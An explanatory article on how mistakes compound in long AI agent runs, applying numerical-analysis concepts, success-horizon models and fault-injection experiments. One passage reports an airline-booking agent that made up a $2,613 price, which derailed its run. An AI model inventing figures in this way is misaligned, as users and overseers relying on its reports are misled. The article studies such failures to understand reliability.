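# How errors amplify across long chains of agent reasoning and tool calls

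## What is an agent run, and what do numerical analysts mean by stability?

A language model is a program that produces text, piece by piece, in response to the text it receives. An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, calls an outside program such as a search engine or a booking system, reads the result and chooses again. *Building effective agents*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, gives much the same definition. A step is either a piece of reasoning or one call to an outside program (a tool call) with its result. A run is one complete attempt at a task, from first step to last. Some runs take a handful of steps, while the failed programming runs collected in *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) averaged about 120.

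Later steps in an agent run build on the results of earlier ones, so an early mistake may disappear, stay the same or grow. Anthropic lists "the potential for compounding errors" among the drawbacks of letting an agent act on its own. Mathematicians who work in numerical analysis, the study of computation with inexact numbers, took up a similar problem much earlier. Computers round most of the numbers they handle. In some long calculations the rounding errors stay harmless, and in others they grow large enough to make the answer useless. Numerical analysts can often predict which will happen, and their vocabulary may help explain what happens to early mistakes in agent runs.

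### A misread date

Suppose a user in London asks an agent to book a flight to Lisbon for a conference on 03/06/2027, to reserve a hotel for two nights, and to tell a colleague, Ana, when the flight lands. In British usage the date means 3 June. The run goes like this:

1. The agent reasons that the conference is on 6 March, so the user should fly on 5 March.
2. It searches for flights on 5 March and gets a list.
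3. It buys the cheapest ticket, which is non-refundable.
4. It reserves a hotel from 5 March, copying the arrival date from the ticket.
5. It emails Ana the landing time.
6. It reports to the user that the trip is ready.

Only step 1 introduces a mistake. Steps 2 to 5 do what a traveller with a conference on 6 March would want, so an examiner who judged each step against the state it started from would mark all four correct.

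The wrong date is now in two places, the record and the world state. The record is everything the agent can read about its own past, including its reasoning, its actions and the tool results. By step 5 it contains 5 March several times, and some of the repetitions look like independent confirmation. The airline's receipt, for example, shows 5 March only because the agent asked for that date. The world state is what the agent's actions have left behind, which here means a ticket in the airline's database, a hotel reservation and an email in Ana's inbox. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls these two places the "transcript" and the "outcome". In its example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

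The record and the world state can differ. If the agent opens the conference website at step 6 and finds the June date, one sentence of reasoning corrects the record, but the ticket is still for March. To repair the world state, the agent must buy another ticket, cancel the hotel and write to Ana again, and the airline keeps the first fare. If the agent had opened the website at step 2, the mistake would have wasted one search.

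The example is invented, but real agents make similar errors. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate workplace software, lists incorrect date and time calculations as a category of failure. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) describes real airline-booking runs by gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. In one run, the agent made up a price of $2,613, which was more than the true cost. The false price kept the agent from making the booking call, and three more errors followed. In another run of the same task, the agent never checked the details of the customer's existing flight, so it did not cancel that flight when rescheduling, and the final payment was wrong.

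### Condition number, forward error and backward error

A calculation can go wrong because the problem is sensitive to small changes in its input or because the method is poor, and numerical analysts measure the two separately. The standard text is Nicholas Higham's *Accuracy and Stability of Numerical Algorithms* (2002). Higham also set out the main definitions in a series of short essays.

The condition number belongs to the problem. As Higham (2020), in *What Is a Condition Number?*, defines it, it measures how sensitive the exact solution is to small changes in the input data. For a function f of a single number x, the formula is

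|x · f′(x) / f(x)|

where f′ is the slope of f. Roughly, this is the percentage by which the output moves when the input moves by one percent. For the natural logarithm it works out as 1/|log x|. At x = 1,000 that is about 0.14, and a 0.1 percent error in x hardly shows in the result. At x = 1.01 it is about 100, so raising x by 0.1 percent raises the logarithm by about 10 percent. No program, however careful, can get round this. Someone who knows x only to within 0.1 percent cannot know log x to better than about 10 percent. Analysts call such a problem ill-conditioned, and a problem with a small condition number well-conditioned.

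Forward error and backward error are two measures of how wrong a particular answer is. Suppose a program returns 0.0110 as the logarithm of 1.01, where the true value is about 0.00995. The forward error is the distance between the returned answer and the true one, here about 10.5 percent. The backward error is the smallest change to the input that would make the returned answer exactly right. Since 0.0110 is the exact logarithm of about 1.01106, the backward error is only about 0.105 percent.

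*What Is Backward Error?* (Higham, 2020) gives the rule of thumb that the forward error is at most about the condition number times the backward error. In the example, 100 times 0.105 percent gives the observed 10.5 percent. James Wilkinson developed this way of analysing errors in the 1950s and 1960s, and it is useful for telling whether a large error comes from the program or the problem. If the input was already uncertain by 0.1 percent, the program did as well as any program could, and the large forward error comes from the problem.

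Stability is a property of the method. In *What is Numerical Stability?* (2020), Higham calls an algorithm backward stable if it always produces a small backward error, and forward stable if its forward error is never much larger than the condition number makes unavoidable. Every backward stable algorithm is also forward stable, but some methods, such as Gauss–Jordan elimination for linear systems, are only forward stable. In the looser sense that suits agents, a stable method does not magnify its own small errors much beyond what the problem's condition number makes unavoidable. Michael Overton's textbook *Numerical Computing with IEEE Floating Point Arithmetic* explains that conditioning determines the accuracy one can hope for from any algorithm, while stability measures how well a particular algorithm achieves that accuracy.

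Higham is concerned with rounding errors throughout, but he adds that in principle the errors can come from any source, so we can also ask about stability in agent runs.

### One integral, two methods

A classroom example shows how much the method can matter. The University of Toronto's *Error Propagation Example* (2019) asks students to compute the area

I_n = ∫ xⁿ e^(x−1) dx, from x = 0 to x = 1,

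for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The curve lies above zero and sinks as n grows, so the areas must be positive and must get steadily smaller. The first is I_0 = 1 − 1/e, about 0.632. Integration by parts gives each of the others from the one before:

I_n = 1 − n · I_(n−1)

The formula is exact. Starting from I_0 it gives I_1 = 0.368, I_2 = 0.264 and eventually I_10 = 0.084.

Suppose the starting value is too large by 0.000001 and all the later arithmetic is exact. Each step multiplies the previous value by −n, so it multiplies the error in that value by −n too. After ten steps the error has grown by a factor of 10! (1 × 2 × 3 × … × 10), which is 3,628,800.

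| n | True value | Computed value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6321 | 0.6321 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 0.1455 | 0.1454 | −0.00012 |
| 7 | 0.1124 | 0.1073 | −0.00504 |
| 8 | 0.1009 | 0.1413 | 0.04032 |
| 9 | 0.0916 | −0.2713 | −0.36288 |
| 10 | 0.0839 | 3.7127 | 3.6288 |

At n = 10, the true value is about 0.084, but the computed value is off by about 3.6. The computed value is already 4 percent too low at n = 7, though it still looks reasonable. At n = 8 it rises when it should fall, and at n = 9 it is negative, which is impossible for the area under this curve.

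Carrying more digits only delays the failure. NC State University's lecture notes, *Stability*, carry six digits and reach a negative answer at n = 9, from a starting error of less than half a millionth. The Toronto handout uses ordinary MATLAB arithmetic, which keeps about sixteen digits. Its values look sensible up to about n = 15, turn negative at n = 18 and pass 190 million at n = 25, although the handout stresses that the program has no bug.

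The cure is to run the same formula in the other direction. Rearranged, it reads

I_(n−1) = (1 − I_n) / n

and each step now divides the inherited error by n. Start at n = 20 with the crude guess that I_20 is 0. The true value is about 0.046, so the guess misses all of it. The next value down, I_19, comes out as 0.05 against a true 0.048. By n = 16 the error is below a millionth. By n = 10 the method has divided the original error by 20 × 19 × … × 11, about 670 billion, and what remains is roughly 7 × 10⁻¹⁴, well under 10⁻¹². A start that was wrong by 100 percent ends up far more accurate than a start that was wrong in the sixth decimal place. The quantities are the same and the algebra is the same. Only the method differs.

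Whether computing I_10 is a sensitive problem depends on what counts as the input, a point Higham raises when he asks of a calculation, "What is the data?" If the input is the curve and I_10 is the area under it, the problem is about as well-conditioned as a problem can be, because changing the curve's height by at most one part in a million everywhere changes the area by at most one part in a million. The upward method instead computes I_10 from I_0, and that problem is very sensitive, with a condition number of about 27 million.

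Something similar happens in the Lisbon run. The user's request and the conference website together contained enough information to settle the date. The agent reduced them to a single date in step 1 and never went back to them, so every later booking depended on that one reading.

### Damping, accumulation and amplification

A simple recurrence captures the difference between the two directions, and it applies to any process made of steps. Write e_t for the error after step t. Let a be the factor by which a step multiplies the error it inherits, and d the new error that each step adds. Then

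e_(t+1) = a · e_t + d

Starting from no error at all, with d = 0.01, three values of a give very different runs:

| a | Error after 10 steps | After 25 steps | After 50 steps | Share of the final error that came from the first 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.093 | 0.10 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 20% |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 11.6 | 62% |

Setting a = 0.9 produces damping. Each step removes a tenth of the old error, so the total levels off just under d/(1 − a) = 0.1 and would stay there even over a thousand steps. Setting a = 1 produces accumulation, in which old errors stay the same size and the total rises by the same amount each step. Setting a = 1.1 produces amplification. Each step enlarges the old error by a tenth, and after 50 steps the total is more than twenty times what accumulation alone would produce.

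The last column shows how much early mistakes matter. The first ten steps supply most of the final error under amplification and almost none of it under damping. The amplification factor of a single error is its effect at the end of the run divided by its size when it entered, which equals a raised to the number of steps remaining. For an error that enters at the first of 50 steps, this is about 107 when a = 1.1 and about 0.006 when a = 0.9.

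In the table, the three errors after ten steps are 0.065, 0.10 and 0.16, close enough that noise in an experiment might hide the differences. An experimenter who looks only at short runs could easily mistake one regime for another.

In real processes, the multiplier can change from step to step. In the integral it goes from −1 to −10 on the way up, and the final error depends on the product of all the multipliers. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, replace a with a matrix in their recurrence for a reasoning model's state, because an error may have many components. A step can then shrink an error in one direction and stretch it in another, so an error may grow, but need not, when the matrix's largest stretching factor exceeds 1. The new-error term d can also change. If a model makes new mistakes more often once its record contains old ones,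 d rises during the run, which also counts as amplification.

A value of a above 1 can come from the task or the method. The task may be ill-conditioned, so that errors would grow as much with any agent, or the task may be well-conditioned and the agent's method unstable. To tell which, one has to hold the task fixed and change how the agent runs, as the downward recurrence does for the integral.

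### How large is a wrong fact?

All of this assumes that an error has a size, which is doubtful for agents. In the earlier example of the misread date, 6 March and 3 June 2027 are 89 days apart on the calendar, but both come from the same characters in the user's message, read in a different order. Measured by its consequences, the mistake is as bad as any other wrong date that makes the user miss the conference. Higham points out that a condition number depends on how one measures size, so the same run could look well-conditioned on one of these scales and ill-conditioned on another.

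The result also changes in jumps. A traveller who lands an hour late may lose nothing, but one who lands a day late may lose the whole trip. *Condition Numbers*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Arkansas, gives evaluating a function at a jump as its example of an extremely ill-conditioned problem. A task that an agent either passes or fails has this kind of jump built in.

Choices are harder to measure than dates. If an agent sends an email when it should have searched a database, there is no obvious way to measure the size of the error. People who diagnose agents therefore sort errors by kind. *AgentAtlas* (2026) uses non-numerical labels such as wrong tool, wrong argument, missed constraint and misread observation, with a separate label for impact. Qi and colleagues treat an error as a wrong commitment, something the agent states or does that conflicts with its instructions,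 its earlier evidence or its own reasoning, and track what happens to it. Three annotators examined 50 failed runs from two collections published in 2025 and found 331 errors besides the one decisive error in each run. The agents later repaired 62 percent of these, 31 percent persisted to the end, and 7 percent stayed uncorrected but did no harm. For example, one agent counted four search results as two, but no later decision used the count. These outcomes look much like damping and persistence, though they come only from failed runs and don't measure the size of the errors.

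Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a reasoning state is not generally a differentiable vector. They offer their recurrence as a framework for analysis and make no empirical claim for it. In *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) assign sizes to errors using embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model.

One could also count errors instead of measuring them. Let e_t be the average number of uncorrected mistakes after step t. If each step repairs a tenth of them and they cause no others, a is 0.9. If each uncorrected mistake also has a one-in-five chance of causing a new one at every step, a is 1 − 0.1 + 0.2, or 1.1. The recurrence then applies to both wrong facts and wrong choices, but it gives a miscounted list the same weight as a non-refundable ticket bought by mistake. It also assumes that the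 rates of repair and of new mistakes stay roughly steady through a run. The mathematics doesn't guarantee this, so it has to be tested in experiments on agents.

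## How quickly would success fall if errors only accumulated?

The simplest way to count errors leaves out repairs and knock-on mistakes. An agent has to complete n steps, it gets each one right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the task. Its chance of success is p multiplied by itself n times:

P(success) = pⁿ

The step accuracy p is the probability that a step is correct given the state it starts from. In the recurrence for errors, accumulation is the case where a = 1 and d = 1 − p. The average number of mistakes grows linearly with the number of steps, while the chance of having made none falls exponentially. At p = 0.99, an agent completes 10 steps without a mistake 90 percent of the time, 100 steps 37 percent of the time and 500 steps less than 1 percent of the time.

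Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used this formula to argue against language models in slides for his 2023 talks. He treated each token, a word or word fragment, as a step. If each token has a fixed chance of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, a long enough answer is almost certain to be wrong. LeCun regarded this as a fundamental flaw in models that generate text one token at a time.

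The algebra is sound, so the argument depends on its assumptions. It assumes that steps are independent, so a failure at one step doesn't change the chance of failure at another. It also assumes that p is the same for every step, whether the agent is copying a date or designing a database, and however late the step comes. Some models make more mistakes once their record contains earlier ones, which would break both assumptions. The argument further assumes that every mistake is fatal, although agents often make mistakes that have no effect. Finally, it assumes that agents never recover from mistakes, but the agents that Qi and colleagues studied repaired most of their non-decisive errors.

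The formula can still hold when an agent repairs some of its mistakes, if p is the probability that a step leaves no lasting damage. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at 5 percent of its steps but repairs four out of five of these mistakes before they do any harm. Only 1 percent of steps then leave lasting damage, so success falls exactly as it would for an agent with p = 0.99 that never repairs anything. Success can therefore decline exponentially even when an agent repairs many of its mistakes, provided it repairs them quickly and at a steady rate.

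### How many steps a given accuracy allows

Solving pⁿ = s for n gives the number of steps an agent can take before its chance of success drops to s:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

This number is the agent's horizon at success rate s. At s = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the horizon is 0.693 / 0.01005, or about 69 steps.

| Step accuracy p | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
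| 0.9 | 6.6 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When errors are rare, the 50 percent horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon, and each extra nine in p makes it about ten times longer. The difference between 99 and 99.9 percent would be easy to overlook in a test of single steps, but over 120 steps it raises the chance of success from 30 percent to 89 percent.

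For any p below 1, the chance of success approaches zero as n grows, as LeCun argued. But depending on p, it could be close to zero after a paragraph or only after a month of work. An agent that writes 100,000 tokens in a run and succeeds half the time would have a fatal error rate of about one in 144,000 tokens. We need measurements to find out the rate for real agents.

The right-hand column shows that chains must be much shorter for high reliability. An agent with p = 0.999 has even odds of completing 693 steps, but can take only 10 if its user wants 99 percent reliability.

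### A half-life for agents

The most widely used measurements come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) compared agents' success rates with the time skilled people needed for the same tasks, most of them in software. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. The best model then tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

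Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a constant hazard rate could explain how success fell on longer tasks. The hazard rate, a term from survival analysis, is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. If it is constant, success declines with task length as radioactivity does with time, and the 50 percent horizon is a half-life. This is the pⁿ model with minutes of human work in place of steps. An agent with a half-life of one hour has about a 1.15 percent chance of failing in each minute's worth of work. An agent with a 50 percent chance of getting through one day's work has a 25 percent chance of getting through two days' work.

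If the hazard rate is constant, the 80 percent horizon should always be ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50 percent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured ratio was about 0.25 (15 minutes to 59 minutes), which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. The exponential curve fitted METR's results roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable parameter instead of two.

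Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents were "not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes". Human success fell more slowly than a constant hazard rate would predict. People succeeded at about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, and their success at 12 hours was still above 20 percent, compared with a predicted rate near 6 percent. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks. He also pointed out that METR had pooled people of different abilities, which would produce a similar curve even if nobody corrected anything.

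### Ord changes his mind

In February 2026 Ord withdrew the constant hazard rate. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* credits a new analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution. This is the standard next step up from a constant hazard rate, and it adds a shape parameter k. If T is the 50 percent horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

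S(t) = 0.5^((t/T)^k)

The formula reduces to Ord's half-life when k = 1. The hazard rate rises as the task goes on if k is above 1, as it does for ageing machinery, and falls if k is below 1. Hamilton estimated k to be below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. At k = 0.6, the hazard rate drops by about a quarter each time the task length doubles.

If an agent has a 50 percent horizon of one hour and a constant hazard rate, it must survive four half-lives to complete a four-hour task, so its chance of success is 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent. Under the Weibull curve with k = 0.6, the exponent is 4^0.6, or about 2.3, so its chance is 0.5^2.3, or about 20 percent.

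| Length of task | Constant hazard rate (k = 1) | Typical model (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

All three columns assume an agent with the same one-hour horizon. Compared with a constant hazard rate, the low k in Hamilton's result means a higher success rate on tasks longer than an hour but a lower one on shorter tasks, which makes high reliability harder to reach. With a constant hazard rate, the agent could handle tasks of up to 52 seconds with 99 percent success. With k = 0.6, that limit falls to about three seconds.

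Neither figure deserves much weight. METR's log-logistic curve fitted the data slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord reports that their 99 percent horizons differ by a factor of 20. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he considers it more plausible before looking at the data, but he calls 99 percent horizons "deeply uncertain". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR doesn't report them because measuring them would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

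The estimates for single models are noisy too. Ord had expected Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to have a k closer to that of humans, because its performance was very good at the 50 percent level but only average at 80 percent. But its estimated k was similar to that of other models, and he wrote that he was puzzled.

### Easy and hard tasks can imitate recovery

A mixture of easy and hard tasks produces a falling hazard rate, and so might an agent that repairs its mistakes as it goes along. A falling rate alone therefore doesn't show that the agent is recovering from errors.

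Suppose an agent never repairs its errors. Half of its tasks are easy, and it has a 0.8 probability of getting through each hour of them. The other half are hard, and the hourly probability is 0.2. Both hazard rates are constant. The agent succeeds on 50 percent of one-hour tasks overall. On four-hour tasks, it succeeds at 0.8⁴, or 41 percent, of the easy ones and 0.2⁴, or 0.2 percent, of the hard ones, for an average of 21 percent. The Weibull curve with k = 0.6 gives almost exactly the same result.

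The pooled hazard rate falls because most runs on hard tasks fail early. After an hour, 80 percent of the surviving runs are on easy tasks, so the chance of surviving the second hour is 68 percent, up from 50 percent for the first, even though the agent has not improved. Ord described this effect in a footnote to his 2025 essay, warning that a constant hazard rate might hold for every task and still not show up in the pooled rate.

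METR's tasks do vary in this way. Under the pⁿ model, each run is independent, so an agent working near its 50 percent horizon should pass a given task on some attempts and fail it on others. METR normally runs each task six times, and with even odds on every run, only about 3 percent of tasks would produce six identical results. But when METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it found that OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always passed about a third of them and always failed another third.

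Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 228 tasks and 26 models. If runs were independent and success depended only on the model and the task's length, every run would have had the same outcome in about 60 percent of the sets of repeated runs. The actual share was 83 percent. For a given agent, much of the difference between success and failure comes from the particular task, and task length explains only part of that.

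Single steps show the same unevenness. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, had GPT-5.2 multiply pairs of whole numbers without a calculator. It got every product right for numbers up to 126, but answered 10,314 for 127 × 82 (the correct product is 10,414). It was also wrong about whether the string 11000 contains an odd or even number of ones. With the prompt fixed, the model gets some inputs right and others wrong, and an average accuracy for "multiplication steps" would hide this.

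Agents may still repair many of their mistakes, and they may also face tasks of mixed difficulty. Both would push k below 1. METR's success curve compares the final results of short tasks with those of long ones and does not follow runs from hour to hour, so it cannot separate the two effects.

### Human hours are not agent steps

METR (2026) explains in a note on the method's limitations that a two-hour horizon means a model can replace two hours of serial human labour with a 50 percent success rate, not that the agent works uninterrupted for two hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. An agent often writes a whole program in one go, where a programmer would write some code, test it, look something up and try again.

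So the time a task takes a human is not the n in pⁿ, and agents can improve by taking fewer steps. If the accuracy of each step, p, stays at 0.99, an agent that needs 200 steps for a task succeeds 13 percent of the time, while a newer model that needs only 50 steps for the same task succeeds 61 percent of the time.

Difficulty also doesn't rise evenly with human time. If every minute carried the same risk, a model would have 15 times as many chances to fail on a 30-minute task as on a two-minute one. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of METR's tasks was for the models and found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. By their estimates, a model has to improve much less to move its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A flat stretch like this also lowers the apparent hazard rate over that range, because success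 barely falls as tasks get longer.

### What the latest horizons show

METR's most recent figures are from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on 20 November. Public models now have 50 percent horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour.

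The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's estimates to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Most of the human times in the new set of tasks are themselves estimates, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). A horizon, like p, also depends on both the agent and the set of tasks. Faisal cites calculations by the investor Ramez Naam, based on the companies' internal data, that put 80 percent horizons on real workplace tasks at about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI.

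Even if the move from one hour to 27 hours were exact, what it implies about step accuracy would depend on the survival curve. Under a constant hazard rate, the chance of failing in each minute of human work would have dropped 27-fold, from about 1.15 percent to 0.04 percent. Cutting the hazard rate by some factor throughout a task lengthens all horizons by the same factor only if the rate is constant. The version of *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) on the website of Forethought, a research organisation, mistakenly applies this rule to every survival curve. Under a Weibull curve with k = 0.6, halving the hazard rate throughout makes every horizon about 3.2 times as long, so a 27-fold longer horizon requires only about a sevenfold drop in the hazard rate.

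Whatever the shape of the curve, the growth shows that agents now avoid or recover from far more of the failures that used to end long tasks, but it doesn't show whether they make fewer mistakes or repair more of them. The agent in the earlier example makes a mistake at 5 percent of its steps and repairs 80 percent of those mistakes. If it made mistakes just as often but repaired 98 percent, its rate of lasting damage would fall from 1 percent to 0.1 percent and its horizon would rise from 69 steps to 693. Cutting its mistakes to 0.5 percent of steps, with no change in repair, would have the same effect. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* credits the progress up to early 2025 to better reasoning, better tool use, and "greater reliability and self-awareness in task execution". To distinguish fewer mistakes from better repair, an experimenter has to examine individual runs, for example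 by planting a mistake at a known step and checking whether it changes the final result.

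## In which tasks does one early mistake change the final result?

When an experimenter plants a mistake in an agent's run, the final result depends on both the task and the agent. The experimenter can isolate the task's effect by changing one intermediate value, carrying out every later step correctly, and measuring how far the final result moves. That movement divided by the size of the original change is the task's condition number at that point. If an agent's real runs end further off than they would with every later step correct, the agent has made the error worse, and if they end closer, it has repaired some of the error.

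Later steps use the changed value without questioning it unless the procedure includes a check. How much an early mistake changes the final result therefore depends on both the task and the steps used to do it, as with the upward and downward recurrences for I_10.

### A sum, a hash and a square root

Experimenters use running sums to test language models. Suppose a bookkeeper adds up 40 invoices. The subtotal after the tenth should be £1,250, but the bookkeeper writes £1,350 and makes no other mistake. The final total is £100 too high, as it would be with 4,000 invoices, so the condition number is 1 when error is measured in pounds. When error is measured in percentages, the condition number depends on the later invoices. The subtotal was 8 percent too high. If the true total is £5,000, the final error is 2 percent, but if refunds bring the true total down to £50, it is 200 percent.

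A cryptographic hash turns a message into a short fingerprint, called a digest, and is designed so that similar messages have unrelated digests. *The MD5 Message-Digest Algorithm* (Rivest, 1992) describes a hash with a 128-bit digest. MD5 keeps four 32-bit words and scrambles them in 64 steps. Each step replaces one word with a mixture of all four words, a piece of the message and a constant. Each step also adds in the result of the previous one, which Rivest included to speed up the "avalanche effect", where a small change spreads through the whole digest.

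The letters a and c differ by one bit in ASCII, but their MD5 digests differ in 64 of 128 bits. *Design and evaluation of chaotic iterations based keyed hash function* (2017) also reports tests in which changing one bit altered about half the digest.

A wrong bit in one of the four words spreads in the same way if enough rounds remain. The last round rewrites only one word, so an error in its result can change at most 32 bits of the digest. In *SHA-1 and the Strict Avalanche Criterion*, Motara (2016) found that changes took about 24 rounds to spread fully in SHA-1, a related hash with 80 rounds.

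Newton's method for the square root of 2 has the opposite character. It starts with a guess x and replaces it with the average of x and 2/x:

x_(n+1) = ½ (x_n + 2/x_n)

Newton's method estimates √2 by repeatedly replacing a guess x with the average of x and 2/x. If x is too large, 2/x is too small, and their average is closer to the root. Starting from 1, the method gives 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.4142. *Square Roots via Newton's Method* (Johnson, 2015) shows that near the root, a relative error δ becomes about δ²/2 at the next step, so the number of correct digits roughly doubles each time.

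Now let the method reach 1.4142 and corrupt one value:

| Corrupted value | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guess becomes 2.0 | 1.5000 | 1.4167 | 1.4142 |
| The guess becomes −2.0 | −1.5000 | −1.4167 | −1.4142 |
| The number under the root becomes 3 | 1.7678 | 1.7324 | 1.7321 |

In the top row, three steps shrink the error to about four millionths of its original size. In the middle row, the method settles on the negative root, which also solves x² = 2 but is not the intended answer. In the bottom row, it computes the square root of 3, and more steps can't fix that. The method corrects errors in its guess only because it uses the original number again at every step.

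Large scientific programs behave similarly. Coleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Validating LLM-Modernized Scientific Software Through Differential Fault Injection*, planted errors in GAMESS, a chemistry program that repeats a calculation until its description of a molecule's electrons stops changing. Each repetition multiplied the remaining error by a factor a of about 0.39 for one molecule and 0.63 for another. Doubling a one-off error should therefore add 0.74 and 1.49 repetitions, respectively, and the measured increases were 0.82 and 1.50. When the researchers planted the error again at every repetition, the final energy stayed wrong.

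The choice of solver mattered as much as the molecule. The plain solver recovered from errors in methanol's electron orbitals in all 70 runs. The program's faster default solver finished normally but gave a wrong energy in 29 of 30 runs with large errors of the same kind.

### An agent computes MD5

Computing an MD5 digest is a strict test for agents because later steps do not correct a wrong value. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model from 2025, compute digests of short strings through tool calls. Each digest takes 196 calls that depend on one another: two to set up, three for each of the 64 rounds, and two to finish. Ordinary code did the arithmetic, while the model had to make the calls in order, copy the four words of MD5's state from one call to the next, and move them to new positions after each round.

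Since the code was exact, wrong values could enter only through the model's handling of the state. Pai and Xian compared the inputs of every call with those of a correct run and marked the first mismatch. They then introduced only that error into a correct calculation and recorded the digest. This is the procedure for measuring a task's condition number, but with an error an agent actually made. If the digest matches the agent's wrong one, that error accounts for the whole failure. They traced each failed run to a single original error, and the most common was a word moved to the wrong position.

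On one provider's servers, 34 of 105 runs produced a digest, and 21 of those (62 percent) were correct. The other 71 runs looped, stopped early or were development runs that the researchers aborted, and nearly half of them ended within the first 24 calls. On another provider's servers, the same model produced two digests in 73 runs, both wrong.

Under the pⁿ model, 62 percent success over 196 steps implies a per-step accuracy of 99.75 percent. Across all 105 runs, success was 20 percent, which implies a per-step accuracy of 99.2 percent. In MD5, any mistake makes the final result wrong, as the model assumes, but the mistakes were not spread evenly across the steps. Seven long runs skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47, and none of the successful runs did.

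In a harder version, Pai and Xian replaced the code with language models too. One copy of gpt-oss-120b, the driver, still carried the state. For each operation, a worker copy with no memory of earlier calls computed the answer three times, and the driver received the majority answer. The workers' mistakes were typically in addition modulo 2³², where they found the right sum but subtracted the wrong multiple of 2³². Voting removed nearly all of these mistakes.

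The driver's mishandling of the state caused the overwhelming majority of failures in runs with workers. When the driver had made a mistake, the run still failed even if every worker's answer was corrected. Pai and Xian conclude that carrying state is harder for the model than the arithmetic. The failures they describe support this conclusion, but how much harder it is remains unknown because they give no success rate for complete runs with workers and describe the workers' accuracy only as "high".

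The driver also needed its own earlier reasoning. When the researchers removed it from the record, runs collapsed, usually within 12 to 24 calls. Putting the same text back as ordinary messages, outside the model's reasoning channel, did not help.

### What makes a task less sensitive

Agents break down at different points in different kinds of task. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) added subtasks to existing tasks and tested GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025. Success on web tasks collapsed after very few additions, while success on database and operating-system tasks held up longer. The models carried out the later steps themselves, so some of the difference may come from their weaknesses. Other evidence relates more directly to four features of tasks.

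One factor is whether the agent can read the original state again. The bookkeeper could remove the £100 error by going back to the invoices. In a database example from Wang and colleagues, an agent builds an intermediate table and forgets to filter out deleted records. Every later analysis reuses the table, so every count is too high, although the original data are still there. In ordinary programs, new values often overwrite wrong ones. *FlipTracker* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2018) flipped single bits in ten programs, most of them scientific, let the programs keep running, and found such overwriting in all of them. The evidence for agents is more anecdotal. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a simulated survival world, explicit progress counters seemed to keep agents on track through long loops, while agents overlooked closing steps that had no counter.

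An early mistake is also less likely to change the final result when the task tolerates small errors, which a digest or a conference date does not. Depending on the program, between 39 and 93 percent of the runs that Guo and colleagues corrupted still passed the program's own check. A sorting program that puts numbers into buckets by their leading bits ignores errors in the trailing ones. A clustering program assigns each point to its nearest centre, so a slightly wrong distance usually leaves the assignment unchanged.

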